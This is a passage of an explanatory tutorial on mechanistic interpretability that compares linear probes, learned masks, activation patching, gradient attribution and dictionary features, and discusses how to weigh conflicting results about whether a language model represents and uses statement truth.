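# Weighing Conflicting Evidence from Multiple Interpretability Methods

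## Five kinds of evidence about the inside of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output, and try to establish what they represent and how the network uses them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work that out after training.

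Interpretability researchers often use five kinds of tool: linear probes, learned masks, activation patching, gradient attribution and dictionary features. These tools rest on different assumptions, and evidence from one can support a claim about a network while evidence from another contradicts it. What to believe then depends a good deal on what each tool does.

### Layers and activations

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at a given layer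 and token position is called an activation.

Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez and colleagues write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

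where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running total at one position is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A researcher can stop this process at any layer and either copy out an activation to study it, or replace it with a different vector and run the remaining layers. Lincroft and colleagues divide interpretability techniques the same way, into observational ones that leave the internal state unchanged and interventional ones that change it and measure the effect on the output.

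### The hypothesis H

A concrete claim makes the tools easier to compare. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave language models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt with two worked examples, then a new statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then the words "This statement is:". The model's next token should be TRUE or FALSE. Let H be the following hypothesis about such a model:

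*At a certain layer, in the activation over the punctuation mark that ends the statement, the model represents whether the statement is true, and it uses that representation to answer.*

Marks and Tegmark chose to study layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. H combines two claims, one about representation and one about use, and a network could satisfy the first without the second.

Several of the tools also need the model's answer expressed as a single number. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments use $M = \log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$, which is positive when the model gives TRUE the higher probability. Other researchers use the difference between the two logits, which is the same quantity because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both.

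### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many statements, saves one activation from each, and attaches the label "true" or "false". A fitting procedure then looks for a direction $\theta$ in the space of activations such that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. There is more than one way to choose $\theta$. Logistic regression picks the direction that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark also tried something simpler, the "mass-mean" probe, for which $\theta$ is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones.

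A probe gives the researcher an accuracy on statements it was not fitted to, and a direction that can be reused in other experiments. If H is true, accuracy should be high at layer 15 over the closing punctuation mark, and it should stay high on statements about a different subject. Marks and Tegmark found roughly this. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted only to comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Information that a probe can recover is decodable, whether or not the network ever uses it.

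### Learned masks

With a learned mask the researcher looks for the parts of a network that can go without much change in its behaviour. Each part $i$ gets a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network runs with

$$\hat h_i = z_i\, h_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

in place of the original $h_i$. This is the form that De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use for activations. A value of 1 keeps the activation; a value of 0 swaps it for a baseline vector $b$, the same for every input. An optimiser adjusts the numbers so as to drop as many parts as it can while the output stays close to the original. So the network, a set of prompts and a measure of closeness go in, and a list of parts to keep comes out.

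The parts can also be weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, masked the weights of BERT, an older language model, to find subnetworks that could do grammatical tasks. The surviving weights also gave them a rough map, in which those for tagging parts of speech lay in lower layers than those for recognising names.

Suppose a researcher fits a mask to preserve the model's TRUE and FALSE answers. If H is true, the mask should keep the layer-15 activation over the closing punctuation. A mask that drops this activation and leaves the answers intact would count against H.

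### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching is an experiment on a running network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual steps. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one key fact, runs the model on the first and saves its activations. Then the researcher runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one, and records how the output changes. If $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ the replacement, the effect is

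$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

with everything else in the second run left to respond as it will.

The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment tests. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model tracks the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it processes the landmark.

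Marks and Tegmark patched activations from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada into the false statement about Chicago, one layer and position at a time. Patching three groups of activations moved the answer towards TRUE. The first group was over the name of the city and probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model has already computed its answer. The third was over the last word of the statement and its punctuation, and led them to propose something like H. If H is true, patching the third group should give a large positive $\Delta$, and it did. But this is a weaker test of H than a new result would be, because it suggested the hypothesis in the first place.

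Ablation is the same operation with a blunter replacement, either zeros or the average activation over a dataset. Under H, ablating the layer-15 activation should damage the model's answers. Researchers can also ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Directions to Cones* with five Qwen and Gemma models that had to answer Yes or No to factual statements. Removing one direction throughout the network turned between 98.6 and 100 per cent of truthful answers into untruthful ones, as we would expect under H. But they had found the direction by searching for one with this effect, and they removed it at every layer, so the result supports the claim about use better than it supports any claim about a particular layer.

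### Gradient attribution

Patching needs a separate run for each activation, and a large model has a great many. Attribution replaces those runs with an estimate. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ records how fast $M$ changes as each number in the activation changes slightly, and the estimate assumes that this rate holds all the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the exact effect $\Delta$ minus this formula's estimate. Suppose the activation is a single number, $M$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the patch adds 4 units. The estimate is then 2. If running the patched model raises $M$ by 1.5, the error is −0.5.

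This method is attractive because it is fast. *AtP* (2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a given pair of prompts. Some researchers omit the second prompt and rank components by the average size of the gradient alone. If H is true, the activation over the closing punctuation at layer 15 should rank near the top.

### Dictionary features

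A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret one number at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from one place in the first. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where nearly all the strengths $z_i$ are zero for any one activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. The directions $d_i$ are the dictionary features. Nobody supplies labels such as "true" or "false" during the training; a person or another model attaches descriptions afterwards, usually from the texts on which a feature is active.

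The dictionaries are large, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a ready-made dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction.

If H is true, a researcher might find one feature, or a few, active on true statements and inactive on false ones, whatever the subject. This would be evidence only about representation. To test whether the network uses these features, the researcher subtracts their contributions $z_i d_i$ from the activation and measures how $M$ changes, which is again ablation.

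### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers often use masks, patching and attribution to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. The paper automates the last step. For GPT-2 Small's ability to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Under H, a circuit for judging statements would run from the words of the statement to the activation over its punctuation mark, and from there to the position where the answer appears.

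Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces what the full network does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds that the closeness is always relative to some metric and some specific intervention, because the researcher has to put something in place of the parts outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use the score

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

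Here $p_M$ gives the full model's output probabilities on prompt $x$ and $p_S$ gives the circuit's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and any other scores below 0. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often apply a stricter standard, counting a circuit as faithful only if the behaviour fails when the circuit is removed and persists when only the circuit is left.

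### Results that look contradictory

A logistic-regression probe trained only on LLaMA-2-13B's activations for comparisons between numbers is more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish words, which favours H. Patching whole activations over the end of a statement shifts the model's answer, which also favours H. Marks and Tegmark also added the probe's own direction $\theta$ to those activations when the statement was false, which is patching with $a' = a + \theta$. They scaled $\theta$ so that, by the probe's measure, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones), the effect was 0.07.

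The choice of probe strongly affects that last number, which on its own suggests that the model makes almost no use of what the probe found. When Marks and Tegmark fitted both kinds of probe to statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, although the probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. Two laboratories with the same model and data could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about H by choosing different probes.

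This is not limited to one model family. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the dictionary features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct twice, by how closely they line up with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer is to them. Only two features appeared in the top sixteen of both lists. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a probe scored 1.000 but steering the model (adding a multiple of the probe's direction) left its rate of truthful answers at zero at every strength. The rate was also zero before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

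### Why nobody can look up the answer

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check H. The labels on the statements record whether facts such as "Chicago is in Canada" are true, but H is a claim about LLaMA-2-13B, and no reference work records how the model reaches its answers. De Cao and colleagues noted in 2020 that the true explanation of a prediction is usually unknown for real tasks and complex models. They first tested their own method on a toy network that compared how often two digits occurred in a sequence. Its internal states had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot them and see what the network was doing.

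Later work has found partial substitutes. Geng and colleagues used ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small, semi-synthetic models with known mechanisms. For ordinary pretrained models they had only previously published circuits, which they did not assume were always the best available. Conmy and colleagues likewise scored their program on how well it recovered circuits that people had already described, and called such measures imperfect. The people who described those circuits had relied heavily on patching, so a good score on this test shows that a new method agrees with patching, which is useful to know but does not establish that the method is right. Testing on small models with known mechanisms avoids this circularity, but it requires assuming that a tool's errors there resemble its errors on a model thousands of times larger.

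The inference problem is to judge how much more or less credible several results make a hypothesis, H, and, when the results conflict, whether the conflict comes from the network or from the tools. None of the results shows the mechanism directly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that every step from a result to a mechanism depends on how researchers made the measurement. The researcher can only estimate how likely each result was if H is true and if H is false, and those estimates come largely from other networks. The results may also share a model, a set of statements or even a probe direction, so one mistake can affect several of them.

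## What each method measures, and when two results can conflict

The truth probe for LLaMA-2-13B was accurate, yet adding its direction to the activations barely changed the model's answers. Both results can be correct, because the probe's accuracy measures what an outside classifier can read from the activations, while the intervention measures what the model does when a researcher changes them.

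A method's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to name the estimand before they argue about a result, because the same word ("mechanism", "feature", "circuit") can stand for different quantities in different papers. Naming the estimand resolves many apparent conflicts between methods but not all of them, and it can be hard to tell which ones remain.

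### Estimands and kinds of evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort estimands using Judea Pearl's three levels of questions about cause. Associational questions ask whether A goes together with B. Interventional questions ask whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions ask whether the answer a model gave to a particular prompt would have been different if A had been different. Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher one. For example, suppose the activations at some layer predict when a model will refuse a request. That layer may be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer may hold another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals.

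The table below follows their classification of method families, except for the rows on learned masks, which extend it.

| Method | Estimand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well a linear boundary in activation space separates inputs that have a property from inputs that lack it | Associational |
| Dictionary features | The directions that best rebuild the activations with only a few active at once | Associational |
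| Gradient attribution | How fast the output changes with a very small change in an activation, on the inputs tested | Associational, though researchers often use it to estimate an intervention |
| Learned mask fitted to a probe's score | A small set of features that reproduces the probe's score | Associational |
| Learned mask fitted to the model's output | A small set of parts that keeps the output nearly the same when a baseline replaces the rest | Interventional |
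| Activation patching | The average change in the output when an activation takes its value from another run | Interventional |
| Ablation | The average change in the output when a component's contribution is zero or a fixed average | Interventional |
| Weight editing | The change in the output after a researcher alters the weights at one place | Interventional |

Gradient attribution is hard to classify. It counts as associational because researchers don't change anything inside the network. But they also use gradients to estimate the effect of a particular patch. If the estimate differs from the effect they measure by running the patch, the two results conflict, since both are values for the same quantity, and the measured effect is correct by definition.

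Counterfactuals seem easy to compute for a raw activation but are much harder for a concept. A transformer is deterministic until it samples a token, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But to find out what the model would have answered had it taken the Chicago statement to be true, the researcher has to change the activation in a way that alters only whether the model takes the statement to be true, and nobody knows for certain which change does that.

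Published claims are often stronger than their methods can support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what each method could establish, and judged 53.5 per cent to be worded too strongly. Language models did most of the annotation, and the scheme treated "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims even where a paper hedged them. When the researchers excused claims flagged only for conventional phrasing, the figure fell to 47.0 per cent. The same scheme would class hypothesis H, which holds that the model *represents* whether a statement is true, as a claim of the strongest kind.

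Two results conflict in the strict sense if no network could produce both when both methods work as intended. For example, two runs of a patching experiment with the same prompts, layer and output measure would conflict if one gave an effect of 0.8 and the other 0.1. A probe accuracy of 95 per cent conflicts with an ablation effect of zero only if we also make an assumption, for example that a network uses whatever a linear probe can read this easily. When researchers say that a probe and an ablation contradict each other, the dispute is usually about an assumption like this.

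### Four outcomes of a probe and an intervention

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested that premise by removing properties from BERT's internal representations and measuring how its behaviour changed. For instance, they tested whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. How well a conventional probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. Tiwari and colleagues note, however, that the removal should take out all of the targeted property and leave unrelated information alone.

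When a probe succeeds and an intervention has no effect, we can conclude that the information can be decoded and that this particular change, at this place, does not affect this output. The network may still use the information, because it may hold several copies of it and the intervention may have missed some. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports such a case in models that answer questions about a text. Standard probes gave no sign that the models used syntax. The researchers then trained probes with dropout, which blanks out random parts of the activation during training so that a probe cannot rely on a single copy. Interventions guided by these probes did change the models' behaviour.

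Other parts of the network can also compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. Or the researcher may have intervened along a poor direction, as the scores of 0.13 and 0.77 for two equally accurate truth probes suggest. So a null result is weak evidence of disuse unless the researcher has shown that the same intervention can produce an effect where one exists.

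Intervening on an activation can also change the output when a probe does not detect the property there. The activation then affects the output, but we do not yet know what information it carries. It may encode the property in a form that a linear probe cannot separate, or it may hold information from which later layers compute the property. The effect may also be unrelated to the property, because patching a whole activation replaces everything else in it, and an artificial replacement can put the network into a state it never normally enters. Sometimes the probe had too few examples to learn from.

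If both the probe and the intervention succeed, the case for H is much stronger, but two gaps remain. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The intervention may also have changed more than the property. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model whose activations distinguished going along with a user from agreeing on the facts, but the vector the researchers added affected both.

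An intervention experiment therefore needs a control task that the intervention should not affect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Its accuracy on navigation puzzles written in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6. In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, a probe could also read spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but removing the corresponding direction caused broad damage, so the researchers could not attribute the effect to spatial information.

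If neither the probe nor the intervention finds anything, we have some evidence that the property is absent, but only at the layer and position tested. Both tools would miss a property stored in several copies and in a nonlinear form.

### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions within a single network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10 per image, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network makes its prediction from that token.

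The patching experiments used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. The network output 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The experiments copied activations from one run into the other, layer by layer, and tracked the difference between the logits for "2" and "1". Copying object B's activation into the run without B changed the output to 2, but only in the early layers, as we would expect if those layers process the contents of each image patch.

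Surprisingly, copying object A's middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. A's activation must therefore have carried something about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes trained to read the total count from object tokens did poorly in these layers. In the final layers, such probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes for the count on the CLS token were about 90 per cent accurate by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

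Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. Their tentative explanation is that attention in the middle layers may still be moving information from the object tokens into CLS, so later layers change whatever a researcher puts into CLS. By the final layers, they suggest, attention has stopped moving the count, so what remains in the object tokens can't reach the answer.

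Part of the mismatch may come from how much precision each test required. The probe had to pick the exact count out of ten possibilities, while the patch only had to switch the answer between 1 and 2, which a rough signal of "more than one" could do. Huang and Chang's results on larger images support this reading. With three objects in the source image and one in the target, patching a single object in the middle layers raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Some of the probes' low accuracy could also come from a shortage of data, since they had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers. Neither point explains the final layers, where the count was easy to read and patching the object tokens had no effect.

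### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues applied nearly all of the tools to one claim. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They then took a published truth probe, which separated true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20, and asked which dictionary features account for it. They ranked the features once by the alignment $|w^\top d_i|$ between the probe's direction $w$ and the feature's direction $d_i$, and once by the average size of the gradient $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is again the model's preference for True over False and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active.

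The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered True or False every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent.

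A comparison of sets of exactly 16 features complicates the picture:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mask fitted to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Only the gradient ranking was meant to reflect the model's behaviour, but its top features did slightly worse than the probe's. The best set came from a mask fitted to the probe's score, with no information about the model's answers. So the study doesn't show that probes find readable features while gradients find the ones that affect behaviour.

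The arithmetic of ablation explains some of this. To a first approximation, removing feature $i$ changes $M$ by

$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

Removing a feature that is inactive on these statements does not change $M$, even if $M$ rises by 2 for each unit of the feature. If $M$ rises by only 0.5 per unit but the feature's strength is 6, removing it lowers $M$ by about 3. The gradient and probe rankings leave out this strength, $f_i$, whereas the mask takes it into account. Inactivity cannot be the full explanation, though, because removing the probe's top 16 features took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the features high in both rankings.

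Despite the study's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, its probe had found something that the model uses. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. One way of dividing that direction among dictionary features failed, and some probes may have no stable division. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic-regression probes with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. All of them were at least 98 per cent accurate in training, but the 30 features that mattered most to the unregularised probe overlapped with those of the most heavily regularised one by a Jaccard index of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets.

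All the rankings in the study and the mask use the same dictionary, so they all miss anything the dictionary fails to capture. Only removing the full direction avoids this problem. The evidence also comes from one model and one layer. These limits make it hard to treat the tools' results as independent evidence about how Gemma judges truth.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The best-known dispute about different questions concerns facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two operations on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activation at one place and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

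$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

The other operation, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its inventors used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large.

Hase and colleagues checked this on 652 facts and found no such relation. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably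 between that layer and the rest. But tracing was also a poor guide to success with other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a fact is carried during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can best change the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. An edit to a different layer can override what the storing layers contribute. If so, a successful edit adds no evidence about where the fact was stored.

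Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this last point more forcefully. They followed an earlier study that used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B, then edited those heads to make the model more truthful. With the earlier study's editing method, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used optimisation to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these matched the effect of training the whole model to be truthful, though none of the five had a high probe accuracy. A successful edit is weak evidence about location if edits in arbitrary places succeed as often.

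Later work has not produced a general rule. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better in places with larger tracing effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing Dream still worked well in layers where tracing effects had dropped.

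Park and Jo also compared causal tracing with two other ways of locating facts, gradient attribution and zeroing out MLP layers. Both agreed closely with causal tracing in each model, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.98, so a quirk of causal tracing is unlikely to have caused the mismatch in Dream. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare averages over broad, overlapping windows of layers, and smooth curves that peak in the same region will correlate strongly. The comparison is also coarser than the question Hase and colleagues studied, since a method can be right about where facts are located on average and still locate individual facts poorly. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing put the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded.

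### Why attribution scores differ

Attribution methods can disagree even when they appear to measure the same thing about the same output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review methods that divide a prediction among the input features. They cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that much of the disagreement comes from choices that users rarely see, above all the baseline and the value function.

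The baseline is the input that the method compares with the real one. Suppose a model returns the first of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and both inputs are 1. The first input gets a score of 1 with a baseline of (0, 0), but a score of 0 with a baseline of (1, 1), because that baseline is identical to the real input. Researchers who patch activations make the same choice when they decide what to replace the original activations with.

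A value function sets what the model's prediction is taken to be when only some features are known. Two common versions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest. The interventional version, on the left, fills in the unknown features from reference inputs $x'$, whatever the known ones are. The conditional version fills them in with values that usually occur alongside the known ones. They agree only when the features are independent of each other.

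Suppose that in the data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. Before either feature is known, both versions predict 0.5. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ leaves the interventional prediction at 0.5, because the model doesn't use $x_2$, but raises the conditional prediction to 1, because $x_1$ must then be 1 as well. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among features, average what each feature adds to the prediction over every order in which one could learn the features. They give $x_1$ 0.5 and $x_2$ 0 under the interventional version, and 0.25 each under the conditional one.

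Both sets of scores are correct. The interventional scores reflect what the model uses, while the conditional scores also assign importance to an input that merely carries the same information. The distinction between used and decodable information therefore also applies within a single family of methods. Better defaults will not remove all such disagreement, since Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

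### Stating the assumptions

If results depend so heavily on choices like these, researchers could be asked to declare them. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, propose a rule borrowed from economics, where anyone who claims a causal effect must state the assumptions needed to infer it from the data. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect can occur even if any one of these assumptions is false, so they argue that validating a causal claim is not the same as identifying the effect.

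Under this rule, researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they would discuss which conclusions would still hold, and to what extent, if the assumptions are wrong.

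Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found no section of this kind in any of them, though six discussed some assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but it is much weaker evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, not the full papers. The coders also agreed poorly on what counts as a partial statement of assumptions.

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for inferring a mechanism from a result. Researchers should treat the unit they study, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information a network represents from information it uses, and causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). They should work out how the roles fit together, and then check which parts of the account stay the same in other conditions or networks.

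The difference between causal relevance and causal role is the least familiar of these, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with songbirds. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down. When they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so it showed that the region was connected to singing, but not that it performed a step the song requires. An ablation in a language model has the same ambiguity. To settle a component's role, researchers have to say what operation they think it performs and predict which later activations should change and which should not.

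### When "different questions" becomes an excuse

There is a good case for tolerating mismatches between methods. Joshi and colleagues compare interpretability methods to ways of examining two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet immediately shows a difference. Their equal weight doesn't refute the magnet's result, because weight and magnetisation are different properties. A researcher who insisted that all methods agree would lose what each of them is good for.

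But the same reasoning can protect any claim. Someone determined to defend H could count a successful probe as support and, if steering then failed, say that steering measures something else. If the probe failed and patching worked, they could say that the model must store truth in a nonlinear form. If the probe and patching both failed, they could say that the information must be in several nonlinear copies. Each explanation is possible, and some have turned out to be true in other networks, but together they leave no result that could count against H.

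One safeguard is to require anyone who explains away a conflicting result to say which part of the hypothesis they are giving up. H holds that the model represents truth and uses that representation to answer. A defender who sets aside a failed intervention because the probe only concerned representation has given up the claim about use. Another safeguard is to fix the rules for interpreting a result before seeing it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model's reasoning along a direction taken from a probe. A check on the experimental set-up failed, so the researchers followed a rule they had written beforehand, declared the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion either way. They listed possible reasons for a mismatch between steering and their other intervention, including a distributed code and a probe that missed part of the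 relevant space, but labelled all of them as untested.

The best safeguard is to test the redundancy explanation directly. If an intervention has no effect because the network holds a second copy of the information, disabling both copies should have an effect. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. This result supports redundancy because activity could have recovered even with both halves silenced.

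Hase and colleagues ran a similar test of their own explanation, that tracing and editing disagree because they answer different questions. If so, the disagreement should shrink as the questions become more alike. They designed four new editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The task closest to causal tracing used the same noisy input and the same goal of restoring the correct answer. Even there, the choice of layer explained most of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect explained only about 3 per cent more. They took this as a sign of "other deeper reasons" for the mismatch. The difference in questions may still explain part of the disagreement, but their experiment leaves most of it unexplained.

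## How often each method is wrong

If two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong. Which one to doubt depends on how often each misses components that matter and how often each flags components that don't.

### From error rates to likelihood ratios

Suppose a researcher already knows that 50 of 100 components are important for some behaviour and the other 50 are not. A hypothetical method flags 45 of the important components and 10 of the unimportant ones. Its sensitivity, the share of important components it flags, is 0.9. Its false-positive rate, the share of unimportant components it flags, is 0.2.

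The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive and a negative result respectively, it is

$$\mathrm{LR}_+ = \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5 \qquad \mathrm{LR}_- = \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.2} = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = \frac{1}{8}$$

A flag is therefore 4.5 to 1 evidence that a component matters, and the absence of a flag is 8 to 1 evidence that it doesn't. A method that flagged 90 per cent of the components that matter and 90 per cent of those that don't would have the same sensitivity, but its results would not be evidence either way.

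The likelihood ratio is the number to use when combining methods, because it stays at 4.5 as long as the two error rates stay the same. The share of flagged components that matter also depends on how many components matter to begin with. Here it is 45 of 55, or 82 per cent, but half of all the components tested matter. If only one in a hundred did, most flags would be false alarms.

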